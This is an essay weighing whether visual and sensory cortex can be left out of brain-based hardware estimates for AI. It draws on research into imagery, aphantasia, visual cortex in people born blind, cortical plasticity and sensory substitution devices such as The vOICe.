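Zheng and Meister estimate sensory input from the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second. That is about 10⁸ times the information rate of behaviour. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles the large volume of sensory and motor signals in parallel, from an "inner brain", which works with the few bits that matter at the moment. They think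 there are plausible explanations for why the outer brain has so many neurons, but not for why the inner brain does.

Zheng and Meister don't conclude that nearly all the brain's computing is used for perception, and that conclusion wouldn't follow. One reason is that the optic nerve can carry at most about 10⁸ bits a second, so the cortex never receives 10⁹.

A bigger problem is that the amount of information in an answer has little to do with how much computing it takes to find. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. Deep Blue, which was equivalent to a 3 million MIPS computer, could execute about 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions in the roughly three minutes allowed for a tournament move. Its output was therefore about 0.03 bits a second, hundreds of times lower than a typist's. Similarly, a mathematician may work for a year to find out whether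 a conjecture is true, and the answer is one bit.

The figure of 10 bits also leaves out most of what goes into an action. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that turning one face of a Rubik's cube counts as a single choice, although it takes a lot of coordination between eyes, muscles and touch. A short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers already share a language and a history. On this view, the measure captures only the slowest and most compressed part of the system. Nobody has measured whether the brain also has a faster internal stream of plans and meanings.

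Zheng and Meister give more direct reasons to think that the inner brain's work needs few neurons. One realistic model of simple decisions uses 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of copies would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, the image classifier, has 650,000 artificial neurons, equivalent to a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

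But AlexNet is a vision model. If its small size shows that the prefrontal cortex is much larger than it needs to be, it shows the same about visual cortex, so it gives no reason to leave only visual cortex out of the estimate.

The prefrontal cortex also has about as many neurons as V1. If it does so little processing, it is hard to see why we evolved to keep tissue that uses so much energy. Bostrom would explain the extra neurons as redundancy, but Zheng and Meister find little evidence of that. A small stroke in visual cortex can destroy vision in part of the visual field, which shouldn't happen if the brain had spare copies of the damaged circuits. They also doubt that the extra neurons are there to compensate for noise, since single neurons can be very precise.

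Zheng and Meister suspect that the experiments are too simple. A monkey that only moves a lever in a few directions won't show what its prefrontal cortex can do. In ordinary life, people switch between thousands of small tasks (making tea takes about 45), and the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of modules to handle them. They call this very speculative. If it is true, the inner brain may need as much computing per neuron as V1 does, and the reduction from leaving out sensory cortex goes back to about a factor of two.

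### Using visual cortex to think

The main argument against leaving out sensory cortex is that people seem to use it when they think. When asked how many windows their living room has, most people say they picture the room and count. Kosslyn (2005) argues in *Mental Images and the Brain* that this kind of imagery uses some of the same areas as sight, including V1.

Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, tested whether visual imagery depends on V1, also called area 17. They first scanned people who had their eyes closed and were comparing sets of stripes from memory, such as judging which stripes were longer, and found that V1 was active. They then used magnetic pulses to disrupt the back of the brain before people did the same task. People did worse than after a sham treatment, both when they remembered the stripes and when they looked at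 them. This is better evidence than a scan alone, because an area can be active without contributing to the task. But comparing stripes depends on fine visual detail, unlike most thinking.

Farah and colleagues measured how large a patient's mental images could be before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, which contain V1. After the surgery, her largest images were about half as wide but the same height. You would expect this if imagery uses visual cortex, since each side of the brain handles half the width of the visual field.

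Other kinds of imagery don't seem to need V1. Kosslyn and a colleague reviewed more than 50 brain-imaging studies and found that early visual areas tend to be active when a task requires detailed shapes, but not when it requires spatial relations. In one of these studies, people mentally built a three-dimensional figure out of blocks pointing in different directions, and V1 showed no extra activity. Brain damage can also impair one kind of imagery and spare the other. A patient with damage to the parietal lobes could picture faces and objects but not directions, while a patient with damage to the temporal lobe had the opposite problem.

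Spatial relations are probably more useful in mathematics than the exact appearance of stripes. This makes V1 look easier to leave out, but it strengthens the case for keeping the parietal areas that Van Essen counts as visual, since the parietal lobes seem to support spatial imagery.

The evidence from brain damage is mixed even for V1. According to *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate*, damage to the occipital lobe doesn't usually abolish imagery, and people can lose imagery while V1 is intact. *Vividness of visual imagery questionnaire scores* cites an analysis of scans from 464 people that found V1 was involved in imagery, but it also cites cases in which damage to the left temporal lobe impaired imagery. V1 probably helps with detailed images without being necessary for imagery in general.

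### People without mental images

About 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they can't form mental images voluntarily. If thinking depended on experiencing images, they should have serious difficulty thinking. But *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* notes that people with aphantasia don't report trouble understanding speech or writing. Lack of imagery doesn't seem to keep people out of science either. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* quotes the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who thought that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation".

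Aphantasia does have drawbacks. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) found that people with the condition reported less vivid memories and imagined futures. People with aphantasia also react less strongly than others to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures.

However, people with aphantasia still seem to use visual cortex when they think. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people who were trying to form images and used the activity in V1 to work out what each person was trying to imagine. This worked equally well for people with aphantasia and people with ordinary imagery.

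The activity differed between the two groups, though. In people with ordinary imagery, a program could use the patterns from seeing something to recognise the patterns from imagining it. This didn't work for people with aphantasia. Their signals also appeared on the same side of the brain as the imagined object, whereas in ordinary vision each side of the brain handles the opposite side of the scene.

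In UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), researcher Joel Pearson says that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu reply in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (2025) that brain activity shouldn't count as imagery if it doesn't resemble perception.

The dispute over the name doesn't affect the hardware estimate. V1 contains information about what these people are trying to imagine, so they aren't examples of thinking with an idle visual cortex. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports a similar result for short-term memory. Researchers could reconstruct remembered images from early visual areas equally well in people with strong and weak imagery, and the information in those areas tracked how precisely people remembered.

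However, a brain area can contain information that the rest of the brain doesn't use. A better test would be to disrupt V1 with magnetic pulses while people with aphantasia try to remember something. If they did worse, it would mean that they use visual cortex to remember even though they form no mental images.

### Do concepts depend on the senses?

Perception might matter even to someone who never pictures anything, if concepts come from the senses. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defends a version of this view called grounded cognition. He argues that thinking about a thing partly re-creates the brain states involved in perceiving it and acting on it, so the concept of a dog includes traces of how dogs look, sound and feel. On the opposing view, a concept is an abstract symbol that the mind can use without the senses.

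In 2003 Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people confirm that a blender can be loud more quickly after confirming that leaves can rustle than after confirming that cranberries can be tart. Switching from one sense to another seems to take time. But words for sounds tend to appear together in speech and writing, which might produce the same delay without involving sensory cortex.

Yudkowsky made a related argument about AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007). He divided a mind into five layers, each built on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Concepts are abstracted from sensory experience, and thoughts combine concepts to produce images in the sensory layer. He criticised earlier AI researchers for assuming that naming a symbol was enough to give it meaning.

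His theory doesn't require human senses, though. He thought an AI could have a modality for computer code, for example. A machine for mathematics might therefore do without a visual cortex, but it would need something else to build its concepts from. A forecaster who accepts this theory has to add some hardware back after subtracting sensory cortex, and the theory gives no way to calculate how much.

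Studies of people born blind can test whether visual concepts depend on sight. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

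The pattern of errors suggests that blind people work out an animal's appearance from other things they know, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but there is no similar way to infer that an elephant is grey. If blind people instead remembered what sighted people told them, colour should have been the easiest part, because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture.

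In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang and colleagues (2020) scanned blind and sighted people to find where the brain keeps knowledge of the colours of fruit and vegetables. Some regions supported this knowledge only in sighted people, but a region in the left anterior temporal lobe, on the side of the brain towards the front, supported it in both groups.

Even a sighted person seems to store the fact that strawberries are red in at least two forms, only one of which comes from seeing strawberries. This is probably the strongest evidence here for leaving sensory cortex out, because color is the kind of knowledge we would most expect to depend on vision. But it doesn't show that the non-visual form is good enough for everything people do with the visual one.

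### Needed for thinking, for learning, or only useful?

People born blind think perfectly well, so thinking doesn't require sight. It is harder to test in people whether thinking requires at least one sense. The blind participants in these studies could hear, touch things and move around, and even someone who is both blind and deaf still has touch.

Sight isn't necessary for learning most concepts, including concepts of things that other people see, although the results for animal colours show there can be gaps. Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that language is an adequate substitute. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They also argue that the visual system does little unconscious learning. Part of the visual cortex reorganised in kittens raised among vertical stripes, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens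 learned only about 2 bits about the world, because only the range of angles they saw had changed.

That calculation seems to overstate how much we learn from language compared with the senses. It counts what the kittens learned about the angles of lines, but not what they need to learn to recognise a mouse. An image classifier has to store far more than a few bits to tell a thousand kinds of object apart, and a growing animal presumably does too. Much of that information may be useless to a mathematician, but nobody has shown which parts.

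The weaker claim that a learner needs some way to check words against the world is still plausible. Every blind person in these experiments could do this. They also learned a language that sighted people had helped to create, so they benefited indirectly from other people's sight. An AI trained only on text would have the same advantage but no senses of its own, so it would be a better test of the claim.

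The best-supported claim is that perception is useful. Imagery makes memories more vivid and helps people judge detailed shapes, and the areas that support spatial imagery may help with geometry. People can manage without some of these benefits, so a machine probably can too.

But in people born blind, visual cortex responds to touch, speech and even arithmetic, so their ability to reason can't by itself show that reasoning can do without it.

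## What does visual cortex do in people born blind, and are they more intelligent for it?

People born blind become mathematicians, lawyers and programmers. If they did so without using their visual cortex, they would be many living examples in support of excluding it from the estimate.

Blindness usually comes from damage to the eyes or the optic nerves, which leaves the visual cortex in place. The visual cortex is active when blind people read, listen and calculate, so whether it can be left out of the estimate depends on how much it contributes to these tasks.

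### Reading with the fingers

Reading Braille takes very fine touch. The dots are about 2.3 millimetres apart, and *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) gives an average reading speed of 7.5 characters a second.

Sadato (1998) recounts his group's 1996 finding that visual cortex takes part in touch discrimination in blind people. The group scanned Braille readers who had lost their sight early in life, and sighted people, while they told things apart by touch. V1 and neighbouring visual areas became more active in the blind readers and less active in the sighted people. Simpler touch that required no judgement didn't activate visual cortex in either group.

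In the group's 1998 follow-up, *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind*, eight skilled blind readers felt strings of eight Braille letters and decided whether each string was a word. V1 was active whichever hand they used. To study touch without Braille, the team had six other blind people and ten sighted people compare angles, widths and characters by feel. The team concluded that touch signals in blind people reach areas that sighted people use to recognise shapes.

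Cohen, Celnik and colleagues (1997), in *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, tested whether this activity helps with reading by using magnetic pulses to disrupt visual cortex while people identified letters by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made about twice as many errors as they did when the pulses went into the air. The pulses to visual cortex didn't impair sighted people's touch.

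In 2000, Hamilton and colleagues described a woman who had been blind from birth and read Braille well until strokes damaged both her occipital lobes. Afterwards she couldn't read it, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged. She is only one patient, but her case fits the results with magnetic pulses.

Magnetic pulses over visual cortex normally make people see brief flashes of light. Ptito, Fumal and colleagues (2008) tried this on blind Braille readers in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, and some felt touches on their fingers instead. Where they felt the touch depended on which part of visual cortex the pulse reached. In these people, the rest of the brain seems to treat activity in visual cortex as touch.

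### Words, sentences and sums

Reading Braille involves both touch and language, and visual cortex might be helping with either. To separate the two, researchers in Israel asked ten people born blind to learn lists of abstract words and recall them silently in a scanner a week later. They had nothing to feel and no words to listen to, but V1 was active, mostly on the left. None of the sighted people who did the same task had significant activity there.

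In these ten people, V1 responded more to remembering words than to reading Braille, while visual areas further along the pathway responded more to Braille. This reverses the usual order, in which V1 does the least abstract work. V1 was also the visual area most involved in remembering words, although the research on mental images made it look like the easiest one to leave out of the estimate.

People with more V1 activity tended to score higher on a standard test of immediate verbal memory. The correlation was 0.81, but with only ten people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The correlation also doesn't show whether V1 was improving their memory or just responding more strongly in people who remembered more.

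A team at the US National Institutes of Health tested whether visual cortex contributes to tasks with words. Nine people who had lost their sight before the age of four, and nine matched sighted people, heard a noun and had to answer with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". Half a second of magnetic pulses began as soon as the noun ended, so it couldn't interfere with hearing the word. These are the average error rates:

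| Area disrupted | Blind | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
| None (sham pulses) | 10% | 10% |
| Touch area for the hand | 9% | 13% |
| V1 | 16% | 11% |
| A later visual area | 18% | 11% |
| Prefrontal language area | 13% | 23% |

Disrupting V1 made the blind group perform worse and hardly affected the sighted group. Most of the extra errors were verbs that didn't fit the meaning of the noun, such as "jump" for "apple", so the pulses weren't simply making it harder to speak. Disrupting a prefrontal area that the sighted group clearly needed impaired the blind group less. The blind group may have been using more areas for the task, although nine people per group is too few to be confident of that.

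Visual cortex in people born blind also responds to sentences. In 2011, Bedny and colleagues found that it responded more to sentences than to scrambled or meaningless speech, even though the tasks with scrambled speech were harder. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response is stronger for sentences with more complicated grammatical structures, and that people with more of this activity do better on grammar tests.

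Arithmetic is closer to the kind of work a text-only system would do. In 2016, Shipra Kanjlia and colleagues scanned 17 people born blind and 19 blindfolded sighted people as they listened to equations, some easier (7 − 2) and some harder (27 − 12). Calculation activated the same parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex in both groups. The blind group also used part of visual cortex, which became more active as the equations got harder. Kanjlia (2020), in *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking*, presents this work as evidence about how far experience, rather than genes, determines what a piece of cortex does.

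People born blind therefore don't seem to move arithmetic into visual cortex. They do it where sighted people do, and visual cortex joins in.

### Losing sight early or late

People who lose their sight as adults generally use visual cortex less for these jobs than people born blind do, as we would expect if it takes them on while the brain is developing. Xiao and colleagues report that visual cortex has stronger or more specialised responses to speech and mathematics in people born blind than in people who went blind as adults. Its activity is also more closely correlated with activity in the frontal and parietal areas that handle these tasks, although blindness that begins in adulthood increases this correlation to a lesser extent.

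According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on *Neuroplasticity*, large-scale cross-modal change occurs only in people who lost a sense at birth. The entry cites a 1999 study by Cohen and colleagues, who found that disrupting visual cortex didn't impair Braille reading in people who had lost their sight after age 14.

That seems too strict as a rule about activity. Sadato (2004) studied people who had recently gone blind and had never learned Braille. Their visual cortex was active when they distinguished things by touch, but sighted people's wasn't.

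Even sighted adults can begin to use part of visual cortex this way. Siuda-Krzywicka (2016) followed them through a course in reading Braille by touch. By the end, reading Braille activated a visual area that normally responds to printed words, and disrupting this area with magnetic pulses made their reading less accurate.

A few months is probably too short for the brain to build new long-distance connections. More likely, touch and language signals already reach visual cortex to some extent in everyone, and blindness or practice strengthens them. V1 may become useful for language and arithmetic only after many years without sight from birth, but later visual areas may start responding to touch without that.

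### Rewired ferrets

Bostrom based his case for a general-purpose cortex partly on Braille reading and partly on animal experiments, including the one in which the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets received visual input. He wanted to know how much neuroscience people would need to understand to imitate a brain. If genes specify a different circuit for every mental ability, programmers would have to copy a huge number of circuits. But they might need only a starting structure, a few learning rules and plenty of sensory data if the cortex starts out much the same everywhere and becomes specialised through its input.

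In the ferret experiments, Sur and colleagues operated on the animals the day after birth. They diverted nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that normally supplies auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained patches of neurons that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in V1. The connections between its neurons had also become more like those in V1, although the surgeons hadn't touched the cortex.

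Von Melchner and colleagues then tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the team destroyed the normal route from the eye to visual cortex on that side, the ferrets could still recognise a light as a light. After the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed too, they mostly couldn't.

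In a different experiment, Kahn and Krubitzer removed both eyes from opossums four days after birth. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* reports that in adulthood, neurons in what would have been V1 responded to touch, sound or both. Kahn and Krubitzer did not redirect any nerves, so the animals' blindness is closer to human blindness.

If cortex is much the same everywhere, sensory tissue and other tissue probably need about the same amount of computing to replace, so leaving out sensory cortex would only about halve the estimate. Cortex can also take on other work when its usual input is missing, which makes it harder to learn from blind people what a brain can do without visual cortex.

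### Existing capacities or new functions?

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer think the field has misread nearly all of this evidence. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections, but reject the idea that a piece of cortex can acquire a new function. To show that it can, they say, researchers would have to find a new input to the area, a computation the area doesn't normally perform, and behaviour that depends on both.

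Even the ferrets don't meet this standard. Surgery supplied the new input, and the map of angles looks like a new computation, but the animals only had to detect a light, which doesn't require such a map. Makin and Krakauer point out that the original team had suggested a simple explanation, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. They also doubt that the surgery would have worked if it had sent the visual input to prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

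Some researchers argue that the visual cortex of blind people may not be receiving new inputs. Activity in sighted people's visual cortex also shows what category of sound they are hearing, although less clearly than in blind people. Without vision, the brain may amplify signals that were always there.

Many visual areas also seem to specialize in the same things in blind people as in sighted people. An area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds more strongly in blind people when they feel a model of a hand than when they feel other objects. Another area responds to visual motion in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. On this view, such areas process information about bodies or movement in everyone, and that information can come from any sense, including through sensory substitution devices.

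In a parallel case, cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting movement. Temporarily shutting down an auditory area that normally locates sounds, by cooling it, removed their advantage in locating things. Cooling the primary auditory area had no effect. In another experiment, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate things by sight, so auditory cortex hadn't replaced the early stages of vision.

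This account fits touch and hearing well, but it fits language and arithmetic less well, because nobody has identified a visual task that resembles parsing a sentence. For language and arithmetic, Makin and Krakauer mostly question the evidence. Complicated tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from a scan which difference caused the activity. Magnetic pulses also affect areas beyond their target, so a pulse over V1 might impair language by disturbing the frontal lobe.

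They also find it suspicious that in the 1997 Braille experiment, pulses over visual cortex disrupted performance more than pulses over the area for touch in the hand. This would be odd if visual cortex were only helping with touch, but less odd if it were helping people recognise letters and words, which Makin and Krakauer themselves mention as a possibility. But that explanation supports their opponents' claim that visual cortex in blind people does something unlike vision.

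Their most striking argument concerns children born with dense cataracts who have surgery as late as age 12. If other functions had taken over visual cortex, sight should come slowly or not at all. But these children see something immediately, and are even fooled by an illusion in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

However, according to *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, people who gain sight late typically have severe visual impairments, and each week of delay before surgery reduces how sharply a child will eventually see. The illusion is good evidence that visual cortex keeps some of its original organisation, but it doesn't rule out that the same tissue had also taken on other work. The poor sight doesn't settle whether it had, because a circuit that never received clear images might develop badly for that reason alone.

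### The replies

Makin and Krakauer were responding in part to *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), in which Marina Bedny argued that human cortex is capable at birth of taking on a wide range of unrelated functions. On her account, an area specialises according to the information it receives, so when nothing arrives from the eyes, signals from the frontal and parietal lobes dominate and visual cortex becomes more like the areas that send them. Saccone, Tian and Bedny restated the case in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024), after the critique appeared.

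In their reply to Makin and Krakauer, Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, and don't claim that anyone has conclusively met it. But they argue that amplifying an existing signal wouldn't explain why activity in visual cortex depends on the difficulty of a sum or the grammar of a sentence. They also report that different parts of visual cortex respond to language, memory and mental control, and that activity in each part is correlated with activity in the frontal or parietal areas used for the same task.

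Scans of infants give some support to both sides. One team compared 475 newborns with 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In the newborns, activity in visual areas beyond V1 was more strongly correlated with activity in prefrontal cortex than with activity in the areas for touch and hearing. Blind adults showed the same pattern, while sighted adults showed the opposite one.

So the link with prefrontal cortex doesn't have to grow after someone goes blind, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But in the infants, language areas weren't specifically paired with language areas, or number areas with number areas. That pairing seems to develop later. An existing connection can carry new information, and what an area does with that information may change.

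A third explanation is that visual cortex responds to effort of any kind. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which blind people did easy and hard versions of several tasks. The hard versions produced more activity across much of visual cortex, and the places that responded most to difficulty in one task tended to do so in the others. In sighted people, a network in the frontal and parietal lobes behaves similarly. Perhaps visual cortex in blind people has become part of this network.

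General effort can't be the whole explanation, because Bedny found a stronger response to sentences than to a harder task with scrambled speech. But many of the studies that found specialised areas compared tasks that differed in difficulty as well as subject. Comparisons of hard tasks with easy ones, meanwhile, can't show whether an area also does something different in each task. Visual cortex may well have specialised areas and also respond to general effort.

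Blind people also differ from one another more than sighted people do in how V1 connects with the rest of the brain, especially the frontal lobes. In one group of people born blind, each person's pattern stayed stable over about two years, so the differences weren't random variation between scans. In another study, the connection between V1 and the left frontal lobe varied with years of education. A single description may therefore not fit all blind people's brains.

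For the hardware estimate, it doesn't matter much whether Makin and Krakauer are right that these functions aren't new. A forecaster needs to know whether visual cortex helps blind people think, and an old function can help as much as a new one.

### Do blind people score higher?

If visual cortex became general reasoning capacity in people born blind, they would have about 50% more cortex for reasoning. By Van Essen's figures, visual cortex is 27% of the cortex, and the areas not assigned to any sense or to movement are 51%. Nobody knows how many points this would add on an intelligence test, but we would expect some improvement in nearly everything.

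The improvements are uneven. The ten blind people who recalled words in the scanner averaged about 1.4 standard deviations above the general population on a standard test of verbal memory, which would be equivalent to a score of about 120 on an IQ scale. Six months after the scan, they correctly identified 80% of the words from the original lists, compared with 69% for the sighted group, although the sighted group had about five more years of education. But activity in V1 didn't significantly correlate with the blind group's IQ.

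In 2020, Loiotile, Lane and colleagues made a broader comparison of 25 people born blind and 52 sighted people of similar age and education. The blind group was better at answering questions about who did what to whom in sentences they heard, especially sentences that lead the listener to expect the wrong structure. They could also repeat longer strings of letters, forwards and backwards, which is a common test of short-term and working memory. The two groups did about equally well on speeded arithmetic and on tests of vocabulary and reading.

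People born blind use visual cortex for arithmetic, but they weren't detectably better at it than sighted people. With groups of this size, though, a difference equivalent to 7 IQ points or less could easily go unnoticed.

In 2017, Occelli and colleagues tested whether the advantage is in memory or in language. People born blind did better than matched sighted people on every verbal task, but the two groups did about equally well on spatial tasks. Results from children look similar. Since the 1960s, studies using the spoken half of the Wechsler intelligence scales have tended to find blind children ahead on digit span (repeating lists of numbers), but not on all the subtests.

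Touch and hearing improve too. *Compensatory plasticity*, a 2014 review, reports that blind people perform better on a variety of sensory and cognitive tasks. But *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation*, a 2024 review, concluded that anatomical changes are a more common response to losing vision than behavioural adaptations. Some of the anatomical changes are losses, such as shrinkage of the optic nerves and of the relay between them and the cortex.

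Overall, test scores suggest that people born blind tend to be better at remembering and understanding spoken language, and at some kinds of touch and hearing, but not noticeably better at reasoning in general. *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* suggests that blind people's visual areas serve the other senses rather than thought. That guess leaves out language, but it has held up fairly well for general reasoning.

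### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Some of the advantage could come from practice, without any help from visual cortex. Blind people can't look around the room for their keys, so they have to remember where they left them, and they also get more of their information by listening than sighted people do. This kind of life would exercise digit span and memory for words.

Practice with Braille doesn't fully explain why blind people have finer touch than sighted people. Some blind readers have finer touch in the finger they read with than in their other fingers, as you would expect from practice. But Sadato (2005) reports that blind people have finer touch than sighted people regardless of how well they read Braille or whether they could see as children. They might still get more practice than sighted people in everyday life, since they use their hands to find and recognise things.

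Practice and recruitment may also depend on each other. If someone relies on verbal memory every day and their visual cortex is available, the practice could recruit it for memory, as the paper on the memory experiment suggested. In that case, it wouldn't make sense to ask how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from the extra cortex.

Other health problems could hide a real gain in intelligence, because the causes of blindness at birth often affect more than the eyes. Among the nine blind people in the verb experiment, four had been born prematurely or had an eye disease associated with premature birth. Premature birth can also harm the brain and tends to lower test scores. Researchers usually exclude people with known neurological problems, but mild damage is harder to detect.

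Schooling matters too, because a blind child may get textbooks late or have a teacher who doesn't know how to teach geometry without drawings. Matching adults by years of education doesn't correct for its quality. On the other hand, volunteers for brain research are often unusually well educated. The blind group in the verb experiment averaged almost 16 years of education, so they probably weren't typical of blind people.

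A full IQ test includes puzzles with pictures, patterns and blocks, so psychologists often give blind people only the spoken half. The spoken half leaves out many of the tasks that measure reasoning with unfamiliar material, and gives more weight to digit span, where blind people do well. Blind people can do versions of the puzzles by touch, but feeling a pattern takes longer than seeing it and demands more memory, so a low score might mean only that the test was harder.

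There are two more reasons why unchanged intelligence wouldn't prove that visual cortex is useless for reasoning. A commenter on the forum post suggested that a human brain may not be flexible enough to make full use of the freed tissue, whereas a species that had evolved without sight might. Another pointed out that blind people still have to find their way around a three-dimensional world. Their visual cortex may be needed as much as a sighted person's, but with poorer information to work from.

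These problems make it impossible to rule out a gain of a few IQ points. To hide a gain of 20, they would have to be very large and all bias the results in the same direction.

### What this means for leaving visual cortex out

If Bedny is right that visual cortex in people born blind processes language and numbers, then they aren't examples of people who think without it. The case of the woman who could no longer read Braille after her strokes is also a reason not to assume that their visual cortex is unused.

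In that case, sighted people are the better evidence. They do the same sums about as well as blind people, without the additional activity in visual cortex. They also produce suitable verbs about as accurately when magnetic pulses disrupt V1 as when they don't. So visual cortex can help with such tasks in a brain that has learned to use it for them, but a brain can manage without it. This evidence supports leaving visual cortex out of an estimate for verbal and numerical work fairly well. The support is weaker for reasoning in general, because visual cortex may be active during a sum even if it shows no extra activity, and sighted people may use it for harder problems that don't fit in a scanner session.

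If Makin and Krakauer are right, the case for leaving out visual cortex depends more on the task. V1's responses to words and numbers might then be amplified background signals that a text-only system could do without. But the later visual areas would be doing the same work on shape, space and movement in blind people as in sighted people. A blind geometer would be using those areas, so we couldn't cite blind geometers as proof that geometry doesn't need them. V1 is 2.2% of the cortex, so leaving out only V1 would lower an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to about 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

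The idea that visual cortex responds to effort in general leads to the clearest prediction about test scores. If visual cortex usefully added to the network that handles difficult tasks, blind people should do better at difficult tasks of every kind. They don't seem to, so either the addition helps very little or it compensates for something else that blindness makes harder. Only the first possibility would favour leaving visual cortex out of the estimate.

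## What does sensory substitution show about what the cortex is for?

Sensory substitution devices can test what visual cortex does more directly than asking blind people to recall words or do sums. Someone who has never seen can receive the outline of a chair or a letter through touch or sound, and researchers can check whether the areas that handle outlines in sighted people respond. The devices also give some idea of how little input a person needs to find out what is around them.

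### Pictures on the skin

Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described the best-known early device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (*Nature*, 1969). It was a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating pins in its back, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid. The person in the chair steered a television camera, and each pin vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. Each pin was either on or off, so a pattern contained at most 400 bits.

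*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes tests of the chair on 25 people born blind, five who lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 sighted people. The blind and sighted people learned to use it in much the same way. When the camera was fixed and nobody corrected them, they were still close to chance after 60 attempts at telling a circle from a square or a triangle. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and the team corrected their mistakes, they made no errors in the third set of 18 attempts and answered within about a second.

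Everyday objects were harder to recognise. A coffee cup or a telephone could take 15 minutes the first time, though often less than ten seconds by the fifth. After more than 40 hours of practice, people born blind could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. One of them, a psychologist, had taught students for years that a thing takes up more of the visual field as it gets closer, but he had never experienced this until he felt an image grow on his back. Others ducked when someone suddenly zoomed the camera in.

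Experienced blind users were still slower and less accurate than people using their eyes. When asked which way a checkerboard was tilting, the blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds, while sighted people looking at a screen were right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds.

Later devices moved the display to the tongue, with 144 points and then 324. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) say it takes about eight hours of training to use one reasonably well. The display gets in the way of eating and talking.

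### Pictures in sound

The engineer Peter Meijer used hearing instead. According to the home page of his system, The vOICe, the prototype reduced each picture to 64 rows and 64 columns in 16 shades of grey, then played the columns from left to right over about a second. Points higher in the picture make higher notes, and brighter points are louder. A white line rising from left to right therefore sounds like a rising whistle, and a vertical line sounds like a short burst of many notes at once.

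*Basic Design Considerations*, a section of Meijer's 1992 paper on the system, gives a formula for the rate at which such a device sends information:

I = M × N × log₂(G) / T

Here M and N are the numbers of rows and columns, G is the number of grey levels and T is the time one scan takes. Sixteen grey levels take 4 bits, and a scan in the prototype took 1.05 seconds:

64 × 64 × 4 / 1.05 ≈ 15,600 bits per second

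Hearing limits how much further this can go. The shorter a note is, the less definite its pitch, so notes that last a small fraction of a second have to be further apart in pitch for a listener to separate them. Meijer took the useful range of hearing to be about 5,000 hertz and calculated that a one-second scan could convey a picture of about 50 by 50 points. Other measurements of hearing suggest that people can separate only 20 to 30 notes at a time, which would make even 50 rows optimistic.

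In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the eye sends by showing natural scenes in motion to guinea pig retinas and recording the spikes of ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The average cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. A human eye has about a million ganglion cells, so at similar rates it would send roughly 10 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister's upper limit of 100 million is for stimuli strong enough to make every cell fire 50 times a second, far more often than the guinea pig cells fired in response to natural scenes.

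| Channel | Bits per second | Compared with The vOICe |
|---|---|---|
| The vOICe, 64 × 64 points | 15,600 | 1 |
| Guinea pig optic nerve | 875,000 | 56 times |
| Human optic nerve, natural scenes | about 10⁷ | about 640 times |
| Human optic nerve, upper limit | 10⁸ | about 6,400 times |

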